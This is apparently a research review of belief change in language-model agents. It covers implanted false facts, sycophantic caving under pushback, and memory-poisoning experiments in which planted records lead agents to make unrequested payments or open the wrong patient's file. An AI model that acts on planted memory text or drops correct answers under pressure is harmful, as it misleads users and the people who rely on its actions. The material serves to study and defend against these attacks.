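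To study *internal representations*, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. A standard probe classed most implanted falsehoods as true, whether they came from a prompt or from training. A stricter probe, designed to detect any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, identified most falsehoods from both sources. It missed only the most plausible of the trained ones, including all those about events after the cutoff. The probe results therefore differ much less between prompting and training than the model's behaviour does. Detecting a falsehood also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, since the probe may have reacted to quirks of the synthetic documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

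Prompted beliefs most likely collapse because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. The model still has the true fact, and a challenge gives it a reason to use that fact. After training on thousands of varied documents, it falls back on the falsehood instead. Part of the collapse may also occur because a false fact in the instructions is a kind of instruction, which a later request to reason from first principles may override.

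*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) provides some support for the first explanation. When Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activity into words. Terms such as "false" and "wrong" came up far more often when the prompt contained the false fact than when it didn't. These terms came up much less in models that had learned the same fact from synthetic documents. Those models were also more likely to stick to the fact when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed.

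Sutradhar and Roger wanted models to stop attributing claims to their prompts, but this habit is useful for an agent under attack. A model that does this can reconsider a claim if the source turns out to be bad. A model that learned the claim in training usually states it as its own knowledge, much like people who remember a claim and forget where they read it. Models trained on a single false fact also became worse at telling real things from fictional ones.

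### Firm knowledge, true or false

The four-turn debate in Slocum and colleagues' experiment tested whether models would accept true corrections, a test that many knowledge-conflict studies leave out. The models failed it for much the same reason that others had passed the earlier tests. In both cases, resistance depends on how firmly training has established the claim, as the entrenchment hypothesis predicts. A model whose training data often included the name of a film's director is less likely to accept a false name, and a model trained on 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F is less likely to accept the true temperature.

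Truth does have an indirect advantage, because true facts fit with the rest of what a model has learned. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as an error when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text. That law contradicts much of the rest of physics. The falsehoods that lasted best contradicted little else, and falsehoods of this kind also fool human experts.

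These experiments show what heavy, deliberate training can do, but they do not measure how often models learn falsehoods this way by accident. They also do not test whether true beliefs are harder to dislodge than false ones. Such a test would train one copy of a model on a true fact and another on a false one, using the same number of documents, and then challenge both with equally good evidence. The challenges were also short, and answers can drift in other ways over many turns. Training can also be used as a defence, as when Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse false notices.

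A falsehood learned in training would affect both copies of the purchasing assistant. The experienced copy's records might correct the falsehood, because models readily follow what is in their context, but for the same reason the competitor's page can mislead that copy.

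## Experiments on long conversations and long reading

An agent's context may hold an hour of discussion, a long report or dozens of search results, all of which can affect its next answer. In some experiments, models changed their views easily as this text built up, while in others they stuck to whatever they had said first.

### Opinions after debate and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task that filled their context, and then asked the same question again. They recorded stated beliefs, such as whether a model supported banning single-use plastics. They also recorded behaviour, meaning tool choices or actions that implied a position, such as picking plastic utensils for an order.

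The researchers filled the context in four ways:

- In debate, two models from different families argued opposite sides.
- In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's view, for example by supplying facts or appealing to empathy.
- In reading, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing.
- In research, a model searched the web on a political topic and wrote a report.

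The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, with the percentage for behaviour in brackets.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 (40.6) | 72.7 (43.3) | 13.5 (10.1) | 1.7 (9.9) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 (40.0) | 27.2 (37.8) | 18.4 (17.8) | 10.6 (14.9) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 (23.9) | 37.8 (25.0) | 12.2 (9.1) | 10.1 (8.1) |
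| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 (17.8) | 24.4 (19.4) | 6.7 (15.6) | 5.3 (10.8) |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 (23.3) | 10.8 (24.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 (25.6) | 9.5 (23.6) |

The debate and persuasion experiments used moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests, while the reading and research experiments used political survey questions, so the left and right halves of the table aren't directly comparable. Research changed fewer stated beliefs than reading did, perhaps because research agents collect short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. Agents' actions often changed by a different amount from their stated beliefs. After research, for instance, Grok 4 changed 11% of its stated beliefs but 25% of its actions, so an agent's stated beliefs are a poor predictor of its actions.

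Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds. The models' stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, but their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. In the reading experiments, they compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens (word fragments) of text. With two conservative books, the models generally changed more answers the more they read. With two progressive books, the models changed their answers early or hardly at all, possibly because they already leaned progressive.

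The changes didn't seem to depend on particular facts in the books. In a smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, and the same share when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell from 17% to 7%, but each figure is based on only about 30 answers. If the general slant of a text can change a model's answers, an agent that checks each claim against its records could still be swayed.

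These were contested questions, so a changed answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Geng and colleagues also measured the changes immediately and didn't test how long they lasted. Most importantly for the protection hypothesis, no group of models first built up a history that supported their views. The results show that new text can change a model's answers, but not whether more relevant experience makes those answers harder to change.

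### Newer models and better controls

Later experiments with other models have mostly used shorter conversations. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested ten models in five-turn conversations. In a sample of 300 conversations, only 31.5% of the models' positions were the same at the end as after the first turn. In most of the changes, the model took a definite position after first giving a neutral answer or refusing to answer, rather than reversing its position. Models conceded points immediately when the user argued with them, but gave way gradually when the user asked for their opinion directly.

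A model may also change its answer just because it is asked twice. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, controlled for this by replaying each conversation with and without a single line of pushback. They ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On moral questions, a mildly worded opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its answer 38 percentage points more often and Claude Sonnet 5 25 points more often, but had no effect on Claude Opus 5. Because models differ this much, the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to any particular current model.

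The effect of pushback was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's earlier answers had been almost evenly split than on those it had always answered the same way. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have a right answer. Under pressure, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work, a difference that a count of changed answers would miss.

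Models may also defend facts better than opinions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) found that models often moved towards opposing arguments on moral dilemmas, at least when the opposing view was close to their own. But on 17 factual questions, Qwen-3.7-Max didn't move towards the opposing answer at all.

It is also unclear whether a model that changes its answer has changed anything like a belief. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that models' internal representations of what is factual can shift during a conversation. They shifted similarly whether the model was generating the conversation or only processing one written elsewhere, which would be consistent with the model playing a role. The model would presumably stop playing that role once the conversation was no longer in its context, unless a memory system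 had stored what the model said.

### Persuasion carried into later tasks

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading an agent on one subject affects its later work on another. Their agents, which mostly used the small model GPT-4.1-nano, gave an opinion on a controversial topic, read an argument against it, and restated the opposing view in their own words. They then did an unrelated coding or web research task. One comparison group had a neutral conversation of the same length before the task, and another had no conversation beforehand.

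| Average per task | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding time | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Number of code revisions | 6.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Web research time | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Compared with the neutral group, agents exposed to persuasion spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more websites, but finished coding in half the time. Jeong and colleagues call this effect persuasion propagation. However, on most measures these agents resembled agents with no prior conversation, so the neutral conversation may have caused much of the difference. Agents that rejected the argument also behaved much like those that accepted it, and the most easily persuaded types of agent didn't reliably show larger effects later.

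A separate test gives clearer evidence that a stance can affect unrelated work. The researchers skipped the persuasion and specified, just before the task, whether the agent believed a claim. Agents assigned to believe the claim ran 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those assigned to disbelieve it and 4.3 for those given a neutral text.

The same experiments show why before-and-after comparisons need a control group. Even when GPT-4.1-nano read no persuasive argument, 52% of its opinions changed and stayed changed through eight unrelated questions. With persuasion, 63% to 69% did. Larger models may be steadier, but some of the changes Geng and colleagues counted could be ordinary variation.

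### The pull of a model's own answers

Some of the evidence that models cling to their views comes from experiments that control whether a model can see its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave Gemma advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy, and either showed or hid Gemma's first answer. When the advice contradicted that answer, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible.

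Gemma also gave too much weight to contrary advice. When it couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, compared with 1.1 times for supporting advice. Seeing the answer raised its confidence in that answer. The two errors partly cancelled out, leaving Gemma about 9 percentage points overconfident after contrary advice, instead of 30 points underconfident. This may explain why the same model can seem both stubborn and easily swayed.

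Models can still correct mistakes despite their tendency to stick to earlier answers. Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even and showed it an answer presented as its own. The model switched 75% of the time when that answer was wrong, compared with 9% when it was right. But these answers are very easy to check. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests, adding a written derivation to the model's earlier answer could make the model less likely to change it, whether the answer was right or wrong.

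On moral questions, Huang and Zhang inserted answers that a model seldom gave on its own and presented them as its earlier replies. Without any pushback, models switched to a different answer about half as often as when they answered afresh, and even less often when the inserted answer came with reasons. Under pushback, though, a model that had reasons alongside its usual answer was only about 3 points less likely to give way than one that had the answer alone. A model's earlier text therefore makes its answers more consistent but does little to help it resist someone who disagrees.

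That text can also be forged. Wang and Koch falsely told GPT-4o that it had previously chosen a position it didn't prefer, and it adopted the position 91% of the time. It did so 44% of the time when they attributed the position to the user, and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. Newer models were much less susceptible. GPT-5.4 adopted its supposed earlier answer only 12% of the time. But seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of the positions they had adopted, even after an argument for their original view.

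A model's answer to one question can even affect its answers to different questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, made 22 open-weight models answer yes or no to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a related one, such as whether it is mainly a hobby. The first answer sometimes made the same answer to the second question more likely and sometimes less likely. An early error can therefore influence later judgements even when the later questions don't mention it.

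### Why a rational agent can't predict its next update

A model that reasons at length adds text to its context with every step. To test whether this text entrenches the model's first opinion, researchers have used the fact that a Bayesian agent can't expect its next update to raise or lower its belief on average.

Suppose the purchasing assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the supplier's certificate is valid, and is about to check a register that is right 90% of the time. The register has a 74% chance of listing the certificate as valid, which would raise the assistant's confidence to 97%, and a 26% chance of listing it as lapsed, which would lower the assistant's confidence to 31%. The average of these two confidence levels, weighted by their chances, is exactly 80%.

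Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to measure entrenchment across many questions. For each question, they recorded the model's earlier belief b, as a probability, and the later change Δb. They then fitted the line

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error.

The Martingale score is the slope, β₁, which should be zero for a rational agent. A positive score means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call entrenchment, and a negative score means they tend to move back. For example, if the score is 0.1 and a belief of 50% stays the same on average, a belief of 80% would on average rise to 83% at the next step, and one of 20% would fall to 17%. The score can reveal this pattern even when nobody knows the right answers.

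He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three different prompts. The models reasoned step by step about future events, contested opinions and whether to accept academic papers, and GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each step. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The average was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. Asking the models to think critically lowered the overall average only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072.

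More entrenched models also made worse forecasts. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and giving every event a 50% chance scores 0.25. Models with a Martingale score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those with a score of about 0.04 did worse. The experiments tested only how models responded to their own reasoning, not how they would update on new evidence from outside.

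### Overreaction to experimental data

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* by having five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best option in seven sets of real experimental results. For example, a model might choose ingredients and a temperature for a chemical reaction, see the yields, and then choose the next batch. Some prompts gave the chemical names, some replaced them with generic labels, and some disguised the problem as a choice among things like cars and trees.

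Akke and colleagues first had to correct the Martingale score for measurement error. If a judge rates a belief too high at one step, the next rating will probably be lower, which looks like an update in the opposite direction. With random errors of variance σ², a perfectly rational agent would get a score of about −σ²/(Var(b) + σ²), where Var(b) is the variance of its true beliefs. They avoided most of this bias by using the rating from the step before, which doesn't share that error. Since random errors push the score down, they can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

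Even after the correction, the scores were negative at every step and with every type of prompt. A second test compared how far the models' beliefs moved with how much their uncertainty fell, which should be equal on average for a rational agent. The models' beliefs moved too far. The first batch of results moved them about three times as much as later batches did, which suggests that it replaced most of what the models had believed before. Akke and colleagues therefore ruled out entrenchment in these tasks. The experiment used only genuine results, not planted ones, but a model that overreacts to true results could easily overreact to false ones too.

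Early data also affected which data the models collected next. The models mentioned exploring new options in their reasoning 92% of the time, but mostly chose candidates similar to those already in their context. Their choices became more varied when the researchers removed past results from the context and left the models a statistical tool that used those results. The added variety didn't clearly improve performance. Still, the findings suggest that an early falsehood could survive even in an agent that readily changes its mind, because the falsehood could keep the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it.

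### Who supplies the new text

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from differences in who supplied the new text. Models became more entrenched in the Martingale experiments, where they wrote it themselves. They often gave way in the persuasion experiments, where another speaker supplied it, and overreacted in the biochemistry experiments, where it consisted of data. A tendency to follow text that has just entered the context could explain all three results, since the text models write themselves usually supports their existing positions.

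Researchers have not yet tested this directly by showing one model the same argument presented in three ways, as its own reasoning, as another speaker's opinion and as data. The closest comparison comes from He and colleagues, who also had two copies of a model debate each other. On forecasts, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero, so an opponent may have prevented the entrenchment. But on opinions and academic papers, nearly all the debate scores were positive. A copy of the same model may also argue less effectively than an outsider would.

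Models don't always overreact to outside information. *DERELAB* (2026) tested reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, such as concluding that a bird can fly and then learning that it is a penguin. On problems with default rules like this one, when the right answer changed, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer 43% of the time and Qwen3-32B 48%. GPT-5-mini did so only 2% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so only 5% of the time on a related kind of problem. The source of the information alone therefore can't explain when models keep an earlier answer.

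The length of an interaction may also matter. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in games with hidden information, models at first updated their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule, but their updates became smaller and less accurate as play continued. If agents overreact to their first evidence and underreact to later evidence, a falsehood would do the most harm when it arrived early, as the entrenchment hypothesis predicts.

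The order in which the purchasing assistant works could then affect its decision. If it reviews its delivery records and writes down why it trusts the certificate before opening the competitor's page, what it wrote may help it resist the false claim there. But the same preparation could make it slower to accept a true notice that the certificate had lapsed. If it opens the page first, the claim may shape how it reads the records.

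## Experiments that plant false records in empty and in filled memories

Researchers can test the comparison between the two copies of the purchasing assistant by planting a false record in an agent's long-term memory, once when the memory is empty and once when it already holds genuine records, while keeping the model and tools the same. Two sets of experiments have done this, and others have varied how many records an agent has or how many it reads at a time. Planted content usually did less harm in fuller memories, largely because the agent saw it less often. The agent can miss a true correction in the same way.

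### Six records in a hospital agent's memory

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues attacked a hospital agent that writes database queries to answer staff questions and stores past questions with its answers. For each new question, the agent retrieves the stored examples with the closest wording, measured by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. All users share one memory, so an ordinary user can affect the answers others get. The attack tried to make the agent open the wrong patient's file when someone asked how long a patient had spent in intensive care.

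In the first condition, the memory held only planted records. In the second, it also held six correct ones, two about the patient in question and four about general health queries. The researchers then raised the number of records the agent retrieves for each question (its retrieval slots) from three to five and to ten.

| Correct records | Slots | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | "Injection success", GPT-4o-mini |
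|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 62% | 53% | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 7% | 0% | 27% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% | 50% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% | 100% |

"Injection success" mostly reflects retrieval for GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers treat it as a measure of storage for Llama. Llama's rate never fell below 93%, so the model kept almost all the planted records even when none of them changed its answer.

With three slots for retrieved records, the correct records kept most of the planted ones out of GPT-4o-mini's context. At least one planted record came up 27% of the time, compared with the 64% expected if the agent had picked three records at random from the six correct and two planted ones. The rate was lower than chance because the correct records about the patient matched the wording of the question better. They still did with four planted records instead of two, so the increase made no clear difference.

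The ten-slot runs show a second kind of protection. Six correct and four planted records exactly fill ten slots, so the agent read all of them, yet the attack still succeeded less often than with an empty memory. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest that Llama followed the pattern of the correct examples. If so, the correct records protected the agent by serving as examples as well as by taking up slots. But a model that copies the most common pattern would also copy false examples if they filled its memory.

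These results come from one pair of patients, one question and two small, old models. The researchers tried 50 wordings of the attack, but a success rate of 6.67% is impossible with 50 runs, so some conditions must have counted a different number of runs. The comparison for Llama is also uneven, because the researchers cleared its memory between attacks in the empty condition but let it keep growing in the other.

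They also predict, without testing it, that attacks on a real hospital system would be very hard because the system would hold millions of records. Most of those records would concern other patients and would rarely compete for the same slots, so the total number of records is a poor guide to how well the system protects any one patient.

### Fifty sessions of unrelated history

Yang and colleagues ran a larger comparison in their benchmark, *MemoryDojo*, with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each run was a series of 5 to 60 tasks, such as updating a standing order, comparing car rentals or posting to a company website. The agent started each task with a fresh context and whatever it retrieved from memory. The planted text appeared once, in something the agent read during the first task. It was meant to make the agent take an unrequested action in later tasks, such as recommending a particular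 hotel or sending a small payment. The researchers tested each memory system in 124 runs, pairing each of 31 task series with each of four such actions.

The agent's memory started empty in one condition. In the other, the agent first took in about 48 recorded conversations between a user and an assistant (roughly 500 messages) on everyday subjects such as which documentaries to watch. The agent then did the same tasks in both conditions.

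The five memory systems differ in what they keep. A-MEM stores linked notes, Graphiti a network of facts, Mem0 short extracted facts, and Memora facts with links to the original sessions. Letta has searchable archives and a small core memory that it puts into the context every time. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without the earlier conversations, then the percentage with them.

| Memory system | Planted text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on, when retrieved | Runs affected at least once |
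|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97, 98 | 70, 38 | 12, 12 | 47, 31 |
| Graphiti | 97, 100 | 13, 5 | 21, 29 | 25, 13 |
| Letta | 97, 96 | 56, 8 | 26, 0 | 38, 0 |
| Mem0 | 49, 48 | 38, 19 | 17, 13 | 32, 22 |
| Memora | 98, 97 | 74, 44 | 11, 12 | 60, 45 |

Storage hardly changed, but retrieval fell in every system, by 41% to 86% of its earlier level. The share of later tasks in which the attack succeeded also fell, for example from 8.2% to 4.7% with A-MEM and from 8.4% to 5.3% with Memora. These lower rates are still enough to do damage over a long series of tasks. With Memora, 45% of runs included at least one successful attack, even at the 5.3% rate per task.

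Once A-MEM or Memora had retrieved the planted text, the agent acted on it about 12% of the time with or without the earlier conversations, so nearly all the protection in those two systems came from the agent seeing the text less often. This makes sense, because conversations about documentaries contain no evidence that an instruction about payments is false.

Letta is the exception. With the earlier conversations in memory, it retrieved some trace of the planted text about 200 times, but the agent never acted on it. Yang and colleagues think the existing records may have affected which new information reached Letta's core memory and how the system summarised it. Their measure counts fragments as retrievals, so some of those traces may have lacked the part the attack depended on.

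History didn't protect the agent during the task in which it first read the planted text. The attack succeeded slightly more often with history than without it in four of the five systems, with the largest increase in Mem0, from 5% to 13% of runs. The planted text was already in the context, so other records couldn't crowd it out. Planted records could also crowd out real ones, and after an attack, agents using A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 became worse at answering questions about the earlier conversations.

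### Crowded out or disbelieved

A simplified example shows how this kind of protection works. Suppose the purchasing assistant has n true records and one false one, all equally relevant to a request, and its software picks k of them at random. The false record then enters the context with probability k/(n + 1), or with certainty if all the records fit. Suppose also that when the false record is in the context, the model acts on it a quarter of the time, whatever else the context contains.

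| True records on the topic | Slots | False record retrieved | Agent misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 25% |
| 11 | 3 | 25% | 6% |
| 39 | 3 | 7.5% | 2% |
| 39 | 10 | 25% | 6% |
| 39 | 3, but the false record is always loaded | 100% | 25% |

With 39 true records, the agent goes wrong much less often than with none, yet the model is exactly as gullible as before.

Now suppose the one new record is a true notice that the certifying body has withdrawn the supplier's certificate, while 39 older records treat the supplier as approved. The notice also reaches the context only 7.5% of the time. Crowding out blocks corrections as often as lies, so it produces the pattern that the entrenchment hypothesis predicts, in which fewer new claims get through, whether true or false. It also favours whoever writes more records. If a competitor plants three copies of the false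 claim among the 39 true records, at least one copy reaches the context about 20% of the time.

In real systems, the number of competing records depends on what the user asks. The forty delivery notes may crowd out the planted claim when a buyer orders valves, but not when someone asks whether the supplier is certified. That question resembles both the planted claim and the note of the March check, so the assistant will probably retrieve both and have to judge between them.

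False records seem to have less effect when a model could already answer the question correctly. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, Sakib and Das (2026) stored false information about multiple-choice questions on machine learning, cybersecurity and networking, then asked an agent those questions. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 98% to 99% of them correctly beforehand, and fewer than 1% of its answers changed in any subject. The smaller Phi3-14B had answered between 60% and 95% correctly, and 17% to 34% of its answers changed. Across four models, 7.8% of answers changed.

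The difference between models suggests that resistance to the false records came mostly from trained-in knowledge. But Sakib and Das counted only final answers, so their figures don't show how often the agent retrieved the false records. They also counted any change of answer, including a change from wrong to right. Quiz questions are also a favourable test of resistance, since most of what a working agent stores isn't in the model's training data.

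### Hundreds and thousands of records

If competition for slots explains the protection, adding records should increase it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50, 200 and 500 background records in two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, the predecessor of Letta. The researchers used GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B as the models. About a tenth of the background records came from the same field as the test question, but the researchers excluded records that closely resembled the question.

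When the store grew from 50 records to 500, the share of answers corrupted by planted content fell by 11 to 25 percentage points, depending on the system and model. With 500 records, planted content still corrupted 39% to 44% of answers. The agents' accuracy without any planted content also fell, by 1 to 8 points. Gao and colleagues attribute both declines to dilution, since a larger store also makes it harder to find the genuine record that answers the question.

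Accuracy fell less than corruption did, so the agents probably benefited overall. But accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't measure how open an agent is to correction. Testing that would have required filling a memory with outdated records and then adding one true update.

A better search method reduced corruption about as much as storing ten times more records did, without the loss of accuracy. Mem0 can search by meaning alone or combine that with keyword matching. Searching by meaning alone lowered corruption and raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and memory size that Gao and colleagues tried. With 500 records, corruption fell to about 21%. This search method doesn't check whether a record is true either, but in this benchmark it happened to retrieve more useful records and fewer planted ones.

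Competition weakened some planted content more than the rest. When Gao and colleagues split a falsehood across several records that did harm only in combination, GPT-5's corruption rate under search by meaning fell from 38% with 50 records to 8% with 500. A drop is expected with only three slots, because all the pieces must be retrieved together. Content that lay dormant until a particular situation arose held up best. It still corrupted 44% to 53% of answers with 500 records in the main experiment, presumably because the situation that makes such a record harmful also makes it a close match.

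*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) planted text that was even harder to crowd out. The paper tuned the text in advance on simulated memories, without access to the agents under attack. It varied the number of genuine records from 100 to 3,000, including records with the correct answers, and gave the agent five slots for retrieved records. In the least favorable of four settings for the attacker, retrieval of the planted text fell from 99% to 77%. With 3,000 records, the attack still worked in 59% to 69% of tests.

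The same experiments varied the number of slots with 1,000 genuine records in memory. The attack succeeded 34% to 39% of the time with one slot, 67% to 73% with five, and hardly more often with nine. In the simplified example, one false record among a thousand equally relevant ones would fill a single slot only 0.1% of the time. The gap between 0.1% and 34% to 39% shows that the number of records matters little when an attacker writes the false one to match the requests it targets. This result also counts against the prediction about hospitals with millions of records, although 3,000 records is far fewer than a million.

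The subject of the other records also matters. In a further test, the memory system gave less weight to older records, and the agent went through another 100 sessions after the attack. The attack still worked 57% to 66% of the time when those sessions were on unrelated subjects, and 49% to 59% of the time when they were on related ones.

At the other extreme, *Membrane* (2026) found that planted records were rarely retrieved. It tested a memory of safe and unsafe examples that helps an agent decide which requests to refuse. After the memory had taken in 80 clean examples, the researchers planted false ones at rates of up to 20%, but these came up in only 2.3% to 7.5% of retrievals. The share of harmful requests that got through rose slightly, from 2.1% to 2.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose more, from 10.8% to 15.4%. Competition from the clean examples was only part of the reason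 for the low figures, because a separate check removed at least a third of the planted examples that did come up. The experiment also had no empty memory for comparison.

### Few records on the topic

A full memory can still contain almost nothing about the subject of an attack. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gave five kinds of office assistant a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar entries before planting false claims, such as a change to a colleague's email address. The assistants stored about 98% of the planted claims. Those using GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash retrieved about 94% of them when a user later made a relevant request. Across all four models, the attacks succeeded about 60% of the time.

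Those figures are much higher than the ones Yang and colleagues found in filled memories, most likely because Torres and colleagues tested each claim with a request it was meant to affect. Yang and colleagues averaged over every later task, most of which had little to do with the planted text. A week of email may contain only one or two mentions of a colleague's address, so even a busy assistant has very few records that could take the place of a false one. Torres and colleagues didn't repeat the attacks on empty memories, so their results can't show whether the week of experience helped.

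ExpeL, an assistant that stores examples of completed tasks instead of facts, was the most resistant to planted claims, which changed its behaviour in 28% to 63% of tests, depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because it treats its memories as earlier examples and not as authoritative statements. But it was by far the most vulnerable to a conventional injected command, which it followed 92% of the time, so its resistance to planted claims doesn't reflect a general ability to recognise manipulation.

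### Arriving early, arriving late

Yang and colleagues also varied when they planted the text. They ran 93 shorter series of tasks, each within one area of work such as banking or travel, so the agent's earlier records were at least about similar tasks. They planted ordinary text only in the first task, and text that an automated process had tuned to each memory system either in the first task or halfway through the series. The table shows the percentage of later tasks in which the attack succeeded.

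| Memory system | Ordinary text, first task | Tuned text, first task | Tuned text, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21 | 44 | 32 |
| Graphiti | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Letta | 15 | 46 | 7 |
| Mem0 | 8 | 21 | 25 |
| Memora | 20 | 30 | 23 |

Tuning made every system more vulnerable, mainly because agents were more likely to act on the text after retrieving it. A-MEM retrieved the tuned text in 93% of later tasks, compared with 90% for ordinary text, but the agent acted on it in 47% of those cases instead of 23%. With Letta, that share rose from 24% to 64%. Crowding out doesn't protect an agent from a more persuasive text that still reaches its context.

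Text planted halfway through a series did less harm than text planted earlier in four of the five systems. This supports one prediction of the entrenchment hypothesis, that early falsehoods have an advantage over late ones. In the fifth system, Mem0, the late text did slightly more harm, even though the system retrieved it a little less often. The comparison also involves different tasks, since only the second half of each series could show the effects of late planting.

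The timing made the most difference in Letta, probably because of its core memory. In one run that Yang and colleagues traced, the planted text entered the core during the first task and was still in the agent's context at the start of the twentieth. Core records are always loaded, whether or not they match a request, so later records can't outrank them. In the longer series of mixed tasks, the attack's success rate declined in the other four systems but stayed at around 15% in Letta, even more than 30 tasks later. When the memory already held other material, the text seems to have seldom entered the core. Such a memory can therefore make an agent either the most or the least vulnerable, depending on what enters it first.

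A true correction would face the same problem. If the core already holds a false note about a supplier, a later notice that contradicts it might end up in the archive, where the agent would have to search for it. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments planted a falsehood and then supplied a correction.

### Agents that read and write freely

Dash and colleagues compared two agent designs, Hermes and OpenClaw, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 test cases that cover six types of attack and seven kinds of work, including email, files and web browsing. Hermes has few restrictions on what it stores, and it loads its saved memory into the context at the start of every session. OpenClaw stores information more selectively and consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

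Hermes was much more vulnerable than OpenClaw overall, and the gap was widest for false claims presented as ordinary information, with no command in them. Hermes stored 65% of these claims and later acted on 42% of the ones it had stored, or about 27% of the total. OpenClaw stored 8% and acted on 6% of those, or about 0.5% of the total.

One type of attack used made-up records of tasks that the agent had supposedly completed. Hermes stored 73% of these records and repeated the recorded procedure in 35% of the cases where it had stored one. For OpenClaw, the figures were 32% and 12%. An agent that learns from its own experience can thus also learn from false records of it, and an agent that loads its whole memory sees those lessons every time.

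The two agents differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any single design choice. Dash and colleagues also used only one model, and for some kinds of work they gave the agent the hostile content directly instead of letting it find the content with its tools. Still, Hermes's higher rate of acting on content it had already stored fits the evidence from Letta, since in both cases the content reached the context without competing for a place there.

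Dash and colleagues conclude that agents built to use memory more freely, to do better at long tasks, are proportionally easier to poison. OpenClaw's low rates may reflect a similar tradeoff. The benchmark measured whether the agents stored false facts but not whether they stored true ones, and an agent that stores 8% of plausible false facts may also store few plausible true ones.

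## Experiments on how memory systems store, weigh and replace claims

Experiments that plant false records seldom supply a true correction afterwards. Other experiments give memory systems both good and bad reasons to change a record, then check what the systems kept.

The change often happens as soon as new information arrives, before anyone asks about it. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes Mem0 as using one call to a language model to extract facts from each exchange, and a second to compare them with similar stored facts and decide whether to add, update or delete. If the purchasing assistant worked this way, the competitor's page could lead it to replace the note of the March check with a false note that the certificate has lapsed, leaving no true record to contradict it.

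### Stability and plasticity in six memory systems

A useful memory needs stability, which means keeping a record when the evidence against it is weak, and plasticity, which means changing the record when the evidence is good. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) introduces MemProbe, a test that measures both. Each of its 56 episodes is a series of about 22 conversations that establish a fact, such as who owns a project, and later give the system a reason to reconsider it. The reason may be good, such as a confirmed handover to a new owner, or poor, such as a colleague helping out for a week.

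The episodes follow four designs from research on human memory:

- In interference, a similar value competes with the original, as when people learn one set of word pairs and then a second set with new partners.
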